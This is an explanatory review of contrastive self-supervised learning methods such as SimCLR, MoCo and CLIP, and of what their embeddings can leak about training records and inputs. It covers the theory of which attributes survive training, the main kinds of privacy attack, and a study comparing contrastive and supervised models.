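# Contrastive self-supervised learning and privacy: what its embeddings leak

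## How contrastive training works and what it could leak

Contrastive self-supervised learning trains a neural network on unlabelled data. The network, called an encoder, turns an item such as a photograph, voice recording or medical scan into a list of numbers, usually a few hundred or a few thousand long. This list is the item's embedding, also called a "representation" or "feature vector". A good encoder gives similar items similar embeddings, so a simple classifier can learn to sort the items from only a few labelled examples, and a search program can find near matches by measuring the distances between embeddings.

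Most image classifiers learn to predict labels that people have given to the training pictures. Contrastive training replaces the labels with a matching task built from the pictures themselves. A program makes two altered copies of each picture, called views, for example by cropping it at random and shifting its colours. Training then adjusts the encoder so that views of the same picture get similar embeddings and views of different pictures get dissimilar ones. Two views of the same picture are called a positive pair, and a view of any other picture is called a negative.

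### SimCLR and its loss

Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced SimCLR, the simplest form of the method, in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. Each training step draws a batch of N pictures and makes two views of each by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. Each view has one partner and 2(N − 1) negatives, or 16,382 negatives in a batch of 8,192 pictures. The alterations have to be severe because crops of the same photograph tend to share a colour distribution. With cropping alone, the encoder can match them by colour and learn little about what they show. On ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.28 million training photographs, a simple classifier using the embeddings of an extra-wide SimCLR encoder reached 76.5% accuracy, matching an ordinary-width network trained on labels.

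The encoder does not feed the training objective directly. A second, small network, the projection head, first converts each embedding into a shorter vector z, and the contrastive loss compares those. For a view i and its partner j the loss is

l(i,j) = −log [ exp(sim(z_i, z_j)/τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(sim(z_i, z_k)/τ) ]

Here sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The sum runs over all other views in the batch, including the partner. The fraction is the partner's share of the total, and the loss is small when that share is close to 1. The constant τ, called the temperature, controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the share.

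If a view has similarity 0.9 with its partner and the batch holds just two negatives, at 0.2 and 0.1, then at τ = 0.5 the three exponentials are e^1.8 ≈ 6.05, e^0.4 ≈ 1.49 and e^0.2 ≈ 1.22. The partner's share is 6.05/8.76 ≈ 0.69, and the loss is about 0.37. At τ = 0.1 the exponentials are roughly 8,103, 7.4 and 2.7, the share rises to 0.999, and the loss drops to about 0.001, so this view contributes almost nothing to training. If a look-alike at 0.8 replaces the negative at 0.2, the loss at τ = 0.5 roughly doubles, to 0.70, while the loss at τ = 0.1 rises to 0.31, some 250 times its earlier value. A low temperature thus concentrates training on the look-alikes, which the encoder can separate only by fine detail. Too low a temperature reduces accuracy, though. In one set of runs, Chen and colleagues got their best ImageNet accuracy, 64.4%, at τ = 0.1, against 59.7% at 0.05 and 58.0% at 1.

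After training, developers usually discard the projection head and keep the encoder, so people store and share the embedding rather than the head's output. This matters for privacy because the embedding can retain more information. The loss acts on the head's output, so only that output has to be insensitive to the alterations. Chen and colleagues measured the difference by adding random rotations to the alterations and then training small networks to predict, from each type of vector, which of four rotations a picture had undergone. The predictions were right 67.6% of the time from the embedding and 25.6% of the time from the head's output, where chance is 25%.

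### MoCo, CLIP and the methods without negatives

MoCo, from *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019), treats the same task as a dictionary lookup. One view is the query, and the other is the matching entry. The non-matching entries, or negatives, come from a queue of vectors saved from earlier batches, so their number no longer depends on how many pictures fit into memory at once. A second encoder produces the entries. At each step, its new weights are a mix of 99.9% of their old values and 0.1% of the first encoder's, so it changes slowly enough to keep old and new entries comparable. He, Fan and colleagues trained MoCo on ImageNet and also on about 940 million public Instagram pictures.

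In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP. They collected 400 million pictures with accompanying text from the internet and trained two encoders together, one for pictures and one for text. Each batch holds 32,768 pairs. Training raises the similarity of the true pairings and lowers that of the roughly one billion wrong ones in the batch. The text serves as the second view, and the only change made to the pictures is a random square crop.

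Some of the evidence on leakage comes from related methods that match views without explicit negatives. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) describes the architectures of two of them, VICReg and Barlow Twins, as similar to SimCLR's; their losses differ. Without negatives, an encoder could satisfy the matching rule by giving every input the same vector, a failure known as collapse. Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, prevent this by penalising coordinates that vary too little across a batch and pairs of coordinates that vary together. Barlow Twins trains each coordinate of one view's vector to correlate with its counterpart in the other view's vector and with no other coordinate. BYOL trains one network to predict the output of a slowly moving average of itself, and Bardes and colleagues remark that nobody fully understands why this avoids collapse. DINO,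 one of five encoders that Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026) examined in *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI*, also trains a student network to match a slowly updated teacher.

Much later work builds on a few of these encoders. Lao (2026), in *Position*, reviewed computer-vision papers that call their methods unsupervised and found that those using an existing pretrained model mostly drew on a handful of families, including DINO, CLIP and MoCo. Systems built on such an encoder inherit whatever information about people it retains.

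### Why people call the method privacy-aware

Its reputation rests on three claims, all of which need testing.

One claim is that contrastive training needs no annotators, so fewer strangers see the data. Nag (2026), in *De sitter og gransker dypt intimt datamateriale*, an article in the Norwegian newspaper Klassekampen, reported that workers at a Meta subcontractor in Kenya had examined intimate video clips from customers' smart glasses to develop AI tools. Researchers on weakly supervised learning have designed labelling schemes to address this problem. *Learning from Uncertain Similarity and Unlabeled Data* (2025) describes one that labels each item with a class it does *not* belong to, so the record never includes the sensitive fact. Contrastive training uses no labels at all, and *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) calls self-supervised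 learning highly relevant to privacy-sensitive settings for that reason. The same work adds that somebody still has to collect the raw recordings, which is itself a privacy problem. People also still choose what goes into the dataset. Lao makes that point about scientific credit, but it applies to privacy too, because someone has still looked at an unlabelled dataset. The claim also covers only who sees the data before training, not what the trained encoder reveals.

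Another claim is that organisations can share embeddings in place of raw data. Bajar and colleagues describe this as a growing practice in medical imaging, where it appeals because nobody can recognise a patient by looking at 512 numbers. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) proposes a system that keeps the raw records and the encoder inside a trusted environment and gives outside parties only vectors, which the paper describes as non-invertible. Its encoder learns from labels, so the argument for sharing embeddings is not specific to contrastive learning. But a contrastive encoder is trained for no particular task, so its vectors may be useful for many purposes, including unwelcome ones.

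The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, has drafted conditions under which such vectors would count as anonymous. Its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted in July as a draft for public consultation, list three: no record is unique to one person, nobody can link a record to another record of the same person, and nobody can draw a specific and meaningful inference about an individual from the data. Being unreadable to humans is not one of the conditions. Data that meet all three are safely anonymous, while data that fail one need further analysis and may still turn out to be anonymous.

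He and Zhang (2021), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks of Contrastive Learning*, point out that the encoder receives two new views of each picture in every pass through the data, and argue that spreading a picture over many views reduces the model's memorization of the original. In their experiments, contrastive models leaked less about membership than supervised models but more about personal attributes. Liu and Qu (2021), in *EncoderMI*, argue that the views can still reveal membership. The loss makes views of a training picture resemble one another, and if the encoder overfits, they will resemble one another more than views of other pictures do. On that reasoning, a trace of the original remains in the similarity between its views. The claim that varied views reduce memorization is also harder to apply to CLIP, which alters its pictures only by cropping them. Radford and colleagues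 say overfitting is "not a major concern" because the dataset is large, but a model can fit well on average and still retain an unusual record. Random alterations also do not provide a guarantee like that of differential privacy, which mathematically bounds how much any one record can affect the trained model.

### Whose record leaks

Two different groups of people have something to lose, and much confusion about the method's safety comes from running them together.

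Training-set leakage concerns the people whose records were used to train the encoder. Liu and Qu give the example of several hospitals that pool their scans to train one encoder, then share it for tasks such as testing for COVID-19 from lung images. A staff member at one hospital who can query the encoder might work out that a particular scan from another hospital was in the pool. This can happen even if no hospital shares its patients' embeddings, because the encoder itself leaks the information.

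Input leakage affects people whose records somebody feeds into the encoder after training. Bajar and colleagues describe a case in which a hospital runs its private brain scans through a public encoder and releases only the embeddings. One patient has also been scanned at another clinic, and an attacker with access to that clinic's scans embeds them with the same encoder and looks for a match. The attack can work even if the encoder never trained on either scan, and none of the encoders they tested had trained on the two collections used for testing.

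Protecting against one of these leaks does little to prevent the other. An encoder trained only on landscape photographs cannot leak patient scans from its training set, but the embedding it makes of a scan may still identify the person scanned. A hospital that never releases embeddings can still expose its patients by publishing an encoder that memorized their scans. The claim about altered copies concerns only training-set leakage, while the claim about sharing embeddings depends on input leakage.

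### What an attacker tries to find out

In **membership inference**, an attacker who already has a record, or a close copy, tries to determine whether it was in the training set. The answer alone can be harmful because, if every training record came from people with a certain illness, membership discloses the illness. Liu and Qu propose that people who suspect a company trained on their public photographs without permission use the same technique to check.

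Attackers commonly build a shadow model, an imitation of the target, to learn how a model's outputs differ between records it trained on and records it didn't. They train the shadow model on half of their own data, hold back the rest, and compare its outputs on the two halves. They then apply the rule they find to the target. The rule should transfer better the closer the shadow model is to the target in data, architecture and training method, so studies have to state what they assume the attacker knows. He and Zhang assume data from the same distribution as the target's and the same architecture. Liu and Qu vary data distribution, architecture and training algorithm separately, which gives eight kinds of attacker.

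**Attribute inference** predicts a sensitive property from an embedding, such as a person's race from the embedding of their face. The attacker trains an ordinary classifier on other embeddings labeled with that property and doesn't need the target's picture.

An attacker can often guess things about a person from facts about people in general, which makes it hard to say what counts as a leak. The EDPB draft compares how well the inference works on two releases, one made from the original dataset and one made after removing that person's record. If it works equally well on both, it came from knowledge of the population and does not count as a leak about that person. Predicting a patient's sex from that patient's own embedding would ordinarily count as a leak, because without the embedding the attacker could only guess from the population. The comparison is harder to make for a trained encoder,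 because it requires training a second encoder without the record.

**Linkage** means establishing that two embeddings come from the same person. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* gives the regulators' definition as a link to a record in a different dataset that relates "with certainty or high likelihood" to the same individual. In practice, the attacker compares a released embedding with each embedding in their own collection and picks the one with the highest similarity score. This doesn't require names, but if the attacker's collection includes them, the match re-identifies the person.

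**Reconstruction** is an attempt to recover the record itself, or something close to it. The attacker tries either to rebuild an input from its embedding (input leakage) or to extract a training record from the encoder (training-set leakage). A promise that embeddings are "non-invertible" means that an attacker can't rebuild the input from them.

How much an attacker can learn depends on their access. A company that offers its encoder over an online interface gives customers black-box access: they can send inputs and receive outputs but see nothing of the network. Liu and Qu regard this as the hardest position for an attacker. The type of output also matters. He and Zhang placed a classifier on top of the encoder and based their membership attacks on its predictions, while Liu and Qu attacked the embeddings themselves, so their results are not directly comparable. Somebody who steals or downloads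 a store of embeddings has the outputs without the inputs. Bajar and colleagues assume that such a person can also run the encoder, which is realistic when the encoder is public. Finally, an attacker may have the model's weights, as anyone can for the CLIP models that OpenAI released. They can then do everything that black-box access allows, without limits on queries, and also examine the network's inner layers.

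### How to read an attack's score

Membership studies usually test an attack on equal numbers of members and non-members and report its accuracy, the share of correct answers. Random guessing scores 50% on such a test. Accuracy is easy to compare across models, but it doesn't always show how an attack affects individuals.

Suppose we test two attacks on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. Attack A flags 600 members and 400 non-members. Attack B flags 201 members and one non-member. Both have 60% accuracy. Precision, the share of flagged records that really are members, is 60% for A and 99.5% for B. Recall, the share of members that the attack finds, is 60% for A and about 20% for B. An attacker who wants to accuse or blackmail a particular person would choose B because the records it flags are almost always members, even though it misses most members.

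The true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate measures this. The tester limits how often the attack may wrongly flag a non-member, say 1 in 1,000, and reports the share of members it still finds (the true-positive rate, also called recall). Attack B finds 20% of members within that limit. Attack A wrongly flags 40% of non-members, so it doesn't qualify unless a stricter threshold brings its false-positive rate within the limit.

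The balanced test also overstates how well A would work outside the laboratory, where members may be rare. If an attacker checks 100,000 pictures of which 1,000 are members, A flags the same 600 members along with 39,600 others, and its precision falls to 1.5%. B flags 201 members and 99 others, so two thirds of the pictures it flags are still members. An attack with an accuracy somewhat above 50% can therefore be of little use in practice, while one with an accuracy close to 50% can still expose some members.

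Scores for the other attacks need their own baselines. In the face pictures He and Zhang used to test whether race could be inferred, always guessing the most common of the five groups is right 42.1% of the time, so an attack with 42% accuracy does no better than guessing without the embeddings. For sex, Bajar and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which gives both groups equal weight, so guessing scores 50% even if one group is larger. For linkage, they report how often the nearest embedding belongs to the right person. A random guess among 69 people is right about 1.4% of the time, and this rate falls as the number of people grows, so a linkage rate means little without the number of people in the search.

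## Theory: why matching views gives useful features, and what those features keep

Contrastive training uses no labels, yet a simple classifier can sort the resulting embeddings by what the pictures show. Theorists have explained this in several ways, and each explanation has consequences for what an embedding retains about a picture or the person in it. Most of the theorems concern the vector that enters the loss, usually written f(x). The stored embedding, which comes before the projection head, can hold more information than f(x).

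### Alignment and uniformity

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, split the loss into two parts. Alignment means that two views of one item get nearby vectors. Uniformity means that the vectors of all items spread evenly over the available space, which is the surface of a sphere because these encoders scale every vector to length 1. With M negatives drawn at random from the data, the loss minus log M approaches the following expression as M grows:

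−(1/τ) E[f(x)·f(y)] + E_x[ log E_x′ exp(f(x)·f(x′)/τ) ]

Here x and y are two views of one item, x′ is a view drawn independently, E is an average, and the product of two unit vectors is their cosine similarity. The left-hand term is smallest when both views of an item always get the same vector. The right-hand term is smallest when the vectors cover the sphere evenly, provided some encoder can achieve that. The gap between the loss and this limit shrinks at a rate of 1/√M, so using four times as many negatives roughly halves it.

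Suppose the vectors have two coordinates, so the sphere is a circle, and τ = 0.5. An encoder that gives every input the same vector gets −2 from alignment and +2 from the other term, which total 0. An encoder that covers the circle evenly but puts the two views of an item in unrelated places gets 0 + 0.82 = 0.82. An encoder that covers the circle evenly and gives both views of an item the same vector gets −2 + 0.82 = −1.18. Minimizing the loss therefore requires both even coverage and matching views.

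Wang and Isola trained encoders of this two-coordinate kind on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Contrastive training spread the vectors more evenly than training on labels did, while keeping views of the same picture close together. They also replaced the contrastive loss with simple measures of these two properties. The resulting features did as well or better on later tasks, which is good evidence that the two properties account for most of what the contrastive loss achieves.

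Alignment and uniformity don't fully explain why the features suit later tasks. A classifier works well when members of a class lie near one another, but uniformity pushes images of two different dogs apart just as it pushes a dog away from a car. In principle, an encoder could be perfectly aligned and uniform while scattering the dog images all over the sphere, so a full explanation also has to connect views with classes.

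### Classes hidden in the data

Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2019) assumed that connection in *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning*. They suppose that the data come from hidden categories, called latent classes, such as "dog" or "tree", which may overlap. A positive pair is two independent draws from one class, so it is more like photographs of two different dogs than two crops of one photograph. Negatives are drawn from the whole collection, and in later tasks a classifier must tell the same latent classes apart.

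Under these assumptions the contrastive loss measures how much better f(x) matches a random member of its own class than a random member of another. Now replace each random member with the average vector of its class. The loss function is convex, so averaging can only lower the loss. But matching f(x) against class averages is already a way of classifying x, so the contrastive loss puts a ceiling on that classifier's loss. With one negative per pair, the result is

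L_sup ≤ (L_con − p)/(1 − p) + sampling error

where L_sup is the classifier's average loss over tasks with two classes, L_con is the lowest contrastive loss that any available encoder reaches, and p is the chance that two randomly chosen classes coincide. The formula subtracts p because a negative from the item's own class costs at least 1 on average, however good the encoder is. With 100 equally common classes, p is 0.01, and a contrastive loss of 0.30 limits the classifier's loss to about 0.293. Every mistake costs at least 1 under the loss functions they use, so the classifier errs at most about 29% of the time, plus the sampling error.

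In practice it did much better. On pairs of classes from CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the class-average classifier was right 92.0% of the time with contrastive embeddings and 95.9% with supervised ones. However, Arora and colleagues had used the labels to draw positive pairs from the same class, so this experiment satisfied their main assumption by construction.

Ordinary contrastive training does not satisfy this independence assumption. In *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021) point out that two crops of one photograph stay strongly correlated even once the class is known. The crops become independent only given the photograph itself, which is far too complex to serve as a class. A low contrastive loss guarantees good features, but training may not find them even when an available encoder would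 produce them. Arora and colleagues give examples in which one available encoder separates two classes perfectly but training selects another that maps everything to a single point.

Theorists have also disputed whether more negatives help. In the latent-class analysis, more negatives mean more accidental draws from the item's own class, and beyond some point this can hurt. Wang and Isola point out that in practice, results have kept improving up to tens of thousands of negatives. *Do More Negative Samples Necessarily Hurt in Contrastive Learning?* (2022) reworks the set-up so that the number of negatives no longer fixes the number of classes in the later task. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Consistency and Generalization of Contrastive Representation Learning*, address the sampling error. With n pairs and m negatives, earlier bounds on this error grew as m/√n or (log m)/√n,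 while theirs shrinks as 1/√m + 1/√n for training without labels. Going from 100 negatives to 10,000 makes the m/√n bound 100 times worse but cuts the 1/√m term to a tenth.

Li and colleagues also prove that as an encoder's contrastive loss approaches its minimum, its ranking of candidates approaches the best possible one, measured by the chance that a true partner scores higher than a random item. When the partner is another view of the same picture, this amounts to a guarantee of recognition, which linkage attacks rely on. The guarantee covers only the kinds of views used in training, so it would extend to a second photograph of the same person only as far as that photograph resembles such a view.

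The independence assumption also matters for privacy. If a positive pair were photographs of two different dogs, the photographs would have only "dog" in common, and the loss would not favor keeping information about which dog it was. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025) proves that under this assumption the contrastive loss bounds the later classification loss from above and below, which makes contrastive and supervised training almost equivalent. But actual views come from one photograph and share the individual as well as the class, so this result does not imply that contrastive embeddings leak as little as supervised ones. Latent classes also don't have to be the categories a developer has in mind. In *Understanding Negative Samples in Instance Discriminative Self-supervised Representation Learning* (2021), one picture can belong to both a "Golden Retriever"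 class and a "white" class. Mathematically, "photographs of this person" could also be a class.

### A graph of shared views

HaoChen and colleagues do not assume independence. They treat every possible view of every picture as a point in a graph and link two points with a weight equal to the chance that one random picture produces both views. Two crops of the same husky photograph have a link, while a crop of a husky and a crop of a cat have practically none. Two very different French bulldogs may have no direct link, but a chain of intermediate bulldog pictures connects them. Classes then appear as clusters, with many links inside them and very few between them.

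Their spectral contrastive loss is a close relative of SimCLR's:

L(f) = −2 E[f(x)·f(x⁺)] + E[(f(x)·f(x⁻))²]

where x⁺ is another view of the same picture and x⁻ is a view drawn independently. Apart from a constant, this loss measures how far the products f(x)·f(x′) are from the link weights of the graph, after a standard normalization. The best approximation with k numbers per view comes from the graph's k leading eigenvectors, which describe its main divisions. An encoder that minimizes the loss recovers them, up to changes that a linear classifier can undo. If the graph consists of three separate clusters and k is 3, all views in a cluster get the same vector, and vectors from different clusters stand at right angles. The encoder has sorted the pictures into classes without seeing a label.

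The theorem for less tidy graphs limits the error of the best linear classifier to roughly α/ρ², ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. It assumes that:

- a classifier could recover the label from a single view with an error of at most α
- the graph has at most m clusters, each well connected inside, so that any division into m + 1 parts leaves some part with at least a fraction ρ of its link weight leading outside
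- the vectors have more than 2m numbers, and at least twice as many numbers as there are labels
- the network is flexible enough to represent an encoder that minimizes the loss.

If α is one in a million and ρ is 0.01, the ratio is 0.01. HaoChen and colleagues expect α to be tiny for photographs, because crops of two different kinds of animal almost never coincide.

*Internal Discrepancy for Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports an objection from Saunshi and colleagues (2022) that assumptions about data cannot by themselves explain why contrastive learning works, because encoders with equally small contrastive losses can differ in usefulness. The kind of network also matters. The 2026 paper replaces the various assumptions with one quantity, the internal discrepancy, which is the distance from the average vector of an item's views to the centre of the item's class,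 averaged over items. The later classification loss is at most about the sum of the contrastive loss, this discrepancy and a sampling error. Under Arora and colleagues' independence assumption, the discrepancy is zero.

The new bound needs no assumptions about the data, but calculating the discrepancy requires class labels, so someone training without labels cannot check how good the guarantee is. The bound also reveals a conflict between the ordinary loss and privacy. In a perfectly aligned encoder, the discrepancy is the average distance between individuals and the centre of their class, so the bound is tightest when individuals within a class are indistinguishable. The ordinary loss treats these individuals as one another's negatives and pushes them apart. Wang and colleagues propose an additional loss that would draw nearby vectors together to improve accuracy.

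In the graph account, the length of the embedding vector limits how finely it can divide the pictures. A short vector may separate only broad categories, but a longer one can start to separate individual people too, if each person's pictures form their own cluster.

### How much information the loss guarantees

A different account uses mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) derived a lower bound on the information that two views share:

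I(view 1; view 2) ≥ log N − loss

N is the number of candidates the encoder chooses from, including the true partner. The derivation starts from the best possible score for a candidate, which is proportional to how likely the candidate is given the first view, divided by how likely it is in general. Inserting this score into the loss and averaging over the negatives gives the bound. The 2018 derivation approximates the sum over negatives by its average, and *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) gives an exact derivation.

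With 4,096 candidates and a loss of 2 nats (the unit of information based on natural logarithms), the views share at least ln 4,096 − 2 ≈ 6.3 nats, or about 9 bits. That is enough to single out one of roughly 550 equally likely alternatives. The vectors also share at least this much information with one another, because the scores are calculated from the vectors alone.

Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, sharpened the inequality. If the true shared information is I bits, then log₂ N minus the loss in bits can be at most

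I − log₂[ (2^I − 1)/N + 1 ]

In the example, this raises the guaranteed minimum from 9.1 bits to about 9.3. It also means that the older estimate is always too low when N is finite and the views share any information. If they share 2 bits, the estimate cannot exceed 1.19 bits with four candidates or 1.93 bits with 64. It can never exceed log N, which is 12 bits for 4,096 candidates, and according to *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation*, views of natural images probably share more than log N. A low loss therefore proves that the vectors carry a good deal of information, but no value of the loss proves that they carry little, so a developer cannot cite a high loss as evidence of privacy.

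The bound also does not determine which bits the vectors carry. Vectors with nine bits about the background satisfy it as well as vectors with nine bits about a face. Perhaps for this reason, the amount of shared information is a poor explanation of how useful the features are. Wang and Isola cite a 2019 finding by Tschannen and colleagues that tighter bounds on the shared information can lead to worse features. Ryu and colleagues modified the loss to estimate mutual information much more accurately, but the features did no better on later tasks. They conclude that the benefit comes from learning the ratios behind the best possible score, in a form that products of vectors can express.

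### Which attributes survive

The information the vectors retain depends on what the views have in common. For example, suppose pictures differ only in which of 8 objects, 8 colours and 512 people they show, with every combination equally likely. Each view gets a new random colour but keeps the same object and person.

A perfectly aligned encoder gives the same vector to the red view of a picture, the blue view, and a view in any other colour that the alteration can produce, so the vector cannot depend on colour. It can still depend on identity, which is the same in both views and helps to find the partner. The table gives the loss with 4,096 candidates, assuming the scores are sharp enough that only exact ties with the partner affect it.

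| What the vector keeps | Average number of negatives tied with the partner | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4,095 | 8.3 |
| Object only | 512 | 6.2 |
| Identity only | 8 | 2.1 |
| Object and identity | 1 | 0.6 |

An encoder that keeps only the object, which may be all the developer cares about, still has a high loss. One that keeps only the person has a much lower loss, and one that keeps both has the lowest. Training therefore favours keeping both, even if nobody labels the people or intends to recognize them.

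Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020) give a definition that makes the argument general. In *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, they call an encoder sufficient if its vector is as informative about the other view as the original view was. If either view alone reveals who the person is, then a vector that predicts the second view as well as the first view does must also reveal the person, so every sufficient encoder keeps identity. *A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Learning via Approximate Sufficient Statistics* (2025) bases its guarantees for later tasks on encoders that are close to sufficient, so the property that makes an encoder useful for many tasks also preserves identity.

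von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, proved a version that covers both what survives and what disappears. They describe a picture by hidden variables of two kinds: content, which is the same in every view, and style, which can change. An encoder that aligns the views while spreading its outputs as widely as possible recovers all of the content and nothing else, up to a reversible transformation. In the toy picture, object and identity are content and colour is style.

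The proof assumes that a smooth, reversible process turns the hidden variables into pictures, that these variables are continuous, and that every style variable has some chance of changing. It also assumes unlimited data, perfect optimization and a vector with exactly as many numbers as there are content variables. Real training meets none of these last three conditions. The paper also notes that ordinary alterations can change several hidden variables together, which may break the condition on style.

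Their experiments suggest that the prediction about what survives is more reliable than the one about what disappears. On artificial data, a second model predicted content from the vectors with scores between 0.98 and 1.00 in every setting, where 1 is perfect. The score for style was 0.07 when all the variables were independent, but 0.80 when style partly depended on content, even though the views still altered style at random. A randomized attribute can therefore still leak to the extent that the surviving attributes predict it. In the toy picture, if each person usually wore one colour, the vector would reveal the likely colour by identifying the person.

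The length of the vector also affects what the encoder keeps. When von Kügelgen and colleagues gave the vector more numbers than there were content variables, the encoder used the extra numbers to store some style, because this spread the outputs further. Encoders in use output hundreds or thousands of numbers, and nobody knows how many content variables a real photograph has.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues also rendered images of three-dimensional objects, with known positions, rotations and colours, to test common alterations. With large crops as the main alteration, the vectors predicted the background colour perfectly, scoring 1.00. Adding colour distortion reduced this to 0.01. The object's position, by contrast, scored 0.09 with large crops and 0.61 with colour distortion alone. Combining small crops with colour distortion preserved the object's class perfectly, but it also unintentionally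 preserved the spotlight's position, which scored 0.93. They warn that the choice of alterations implicitly decides what counts as content, which matters particularly in medical imaging. By the same reasoning, CLIP's random crops do little to make it discard colour, and a caption that names the person in the picture makes identity part of what its two views share.

An embedding does not always keep an attribute that both views share. Tian and colleagues placed moving digits on photographic backgrounds and controlled what the two views had in common. When the views shared only the digit, a classifier using the embeddings misidentified 16.8% of digits. When they shared the digit, its position and the background, it misidentified 88.8%, close to the 90% expected from guessing among ten digits. The encoder had kept the background at the expense of the digit, probably because the background alone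 was enough to match the views. An ideal encoder would have kept all three attributes, as in the toy calculation, but actual training can settle on a shortcut, as it did here with the background. Identity could be lost in the same way if the background is distinctive enough. Identity could also be the shortcut, for instance in cropped pictures of faces where little else varies.

A developer who knows the later task can choose views to suit it. Tian and colleagues show that the best views for a given task share everything relevant to it and as little else as possible. Consistent with this, their experiments with pairs of patches from the same photograph found that accuracy rose and then fell as the patches moved further apart, peaking at an offset of 128 pixels. Stronger alterations to the images also improved accuracy on ImageNet, to 73.0% compared with 69.3% for SimCLR with the same network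 design. Removing shared information can therefore help both privacy and accuracy, up to a point.

This recipe requires knowing the task in advance. When Tian and colleagues trained a program to produce views without any labels, it usually removed too much and gave unstable results. Guiding it with 5,000 labelled pictures raised accuracy on a ten-category test from 82.4% to 86.0%. People who release a general-purpose encoder don't know what others will use it for, so they have no basis for deciding that identity is irrelevant. Some users may want it, for example to find all the pictures of one person in an album.

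Augmentations can also remove an attribute only some of the time. If a random crop contains the face half the time, both views of a picture show it about a quarter of the time. Matching faces still helps in those cases, so the loss still favours keeping identity, but less strongly. How much of a sensitive attribute a real encoder retains must be measured with attribute inference attacks.

### Why the theorems say little about single training records

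These arguments all concern the distribution the pictures come from. They predict input leakage. If identity distinguishes pictures across that distribution and remains detectable in the views, a trained encoder will tend to record it for new pictures too. The theorems barely address whether the encoder has memorized a particular training picture.

The theory deals with the training set mainly through the sampling error, which limits the average gap between performance on the training data and on the whole distribution. If an encoder has memorized 100 of a million training pictures, and its loss on each is 5 nats lower than it would otherwise have been, the average training loss falls by only 0.0005 nats. The sampling error can therefore be small even when an attack can identify those 100 pictures with near certainty.

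HaoChen and colleagues state that their graph contains every possible picture, not just the training set. Two training pictures almost never produce the same view, so a graph of the training set alone would have almost no links between pictures, and each picture would be its own cluster. An encoder that fitted this smaller graph exactly would treat every training picture as a separate class. Their guarantee for finite data avoids this case by limiting how flexible the network is and requiring enough training pictures.

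Wang and Isola reach a similar conclusion using geometry. With perfect alignment, all views of a picture have the same vector, so a thousand pictures occupy at most a thousand points and cannot cover the sphere evenly. The loss is then lowest when each training picture has its own point, far from the others. An encoder might achieve this by using general features that also separate new pictures, or by memorizing details of the training pictures. Both could produce the same training loss, so telling them apart requires a comparison with pictures the encoder has not seen, or with a second encoder trained without the picture in question.

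## Controlled comparison of contrastive and supervised models

He and Zhang's 2021 study, the first to measure both risks, reported that contrastive models leak less about membership and more about personal attributes than supervised models. They trained both kinds of model on the same pictures with the same network designs, then ran the same attacks on both. The differences in leakage were large, but the models differed in more than their training objective, so contrastive learning may not be the only cause.

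### How the comparison worked

He and Zhang used eight image datasets. CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 each contain 60,000 small photographs, in 10 and 100 categories respectively, and STL10 contains 13,000 labelled photographs in 10 categories. CelebA and UTKFace contain faces, which the models classified by gender. Places100, Places50 and Places20 each contain 40,000 photographs, covering 100, 50 and 20 types of scene respectively, and the models classified each scene as indoor or outdoor. They used three network architectures, MobileNetV2, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, whose embeddings have 1,280, 512 and 2,048 dimensions respectively.

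Each dataset was split into four equal parts. The target model was trained on one part, whose images were the members, and a second part supplied the non-members. The attacker used the other two parts as members and non-members for a shadow model. This split left 15,000 training images for CIFAR100 and 3,250 for STL10.

For the contrastive models, He and Zhang trained a SimCLR encoder for 100 passes over 100,000 unlabelled pictures from STL10, and then for 100 passes over the target's own training pictures, also without labels. They then froze the encoder and used the labels to train a linear layer to predict classes from the embeddings. They trained the supervised models from scratch for 100 passes over the labelled pictures. The contrastive models classified new pictures more accurately on most of the datasets. On STL10 with ResNet-18, for example, the contrastive model's accuracy was 72.6%,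 compared with 53.8% for the supervised model.

The membership attacks came in three families, all of which work from class predictions:

- **Neural-network attacks** feed a small network three numbers per picture: the two highest class probabilities and whether the predicted class was right. The network learns from the shadow model which combinations suggest a member.
- **Metric attacks** set a threshold on a single quantity, such as the model's confidence in the correct class or the entropy of its prediction, which measures how evenly the probabilities spread over the classes.
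- **Label-only attacks** see just the predicted class. They alter a picture slightly until the predicted class changes, on the assumption that members need a larger alteration than non-members.

### Less membership leakage from the predictions

On CIFAR100 with MobileNetV2, the neural-network attack was right 93.1% of the time against the supervised model and 62.5% of the time against the contrastive one. On STL10 with ResNet-50, it was right 81.0% and 62.0% of the time, respectively. With MobileNetV2, every supervised model was easier to attack than its contrastive counterpart. Label-only attacks did worse than the neural-network attack and hardly worked on the two-class tasks.

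He and Zhang attribute the difference to overfitting, which they measure as accuracy on the training images minus accuracy on new ones. This gap was 0.678 and 0.249 for the two CIFAR100 models, and across their experiments attacks were more successful when the gap was larger.

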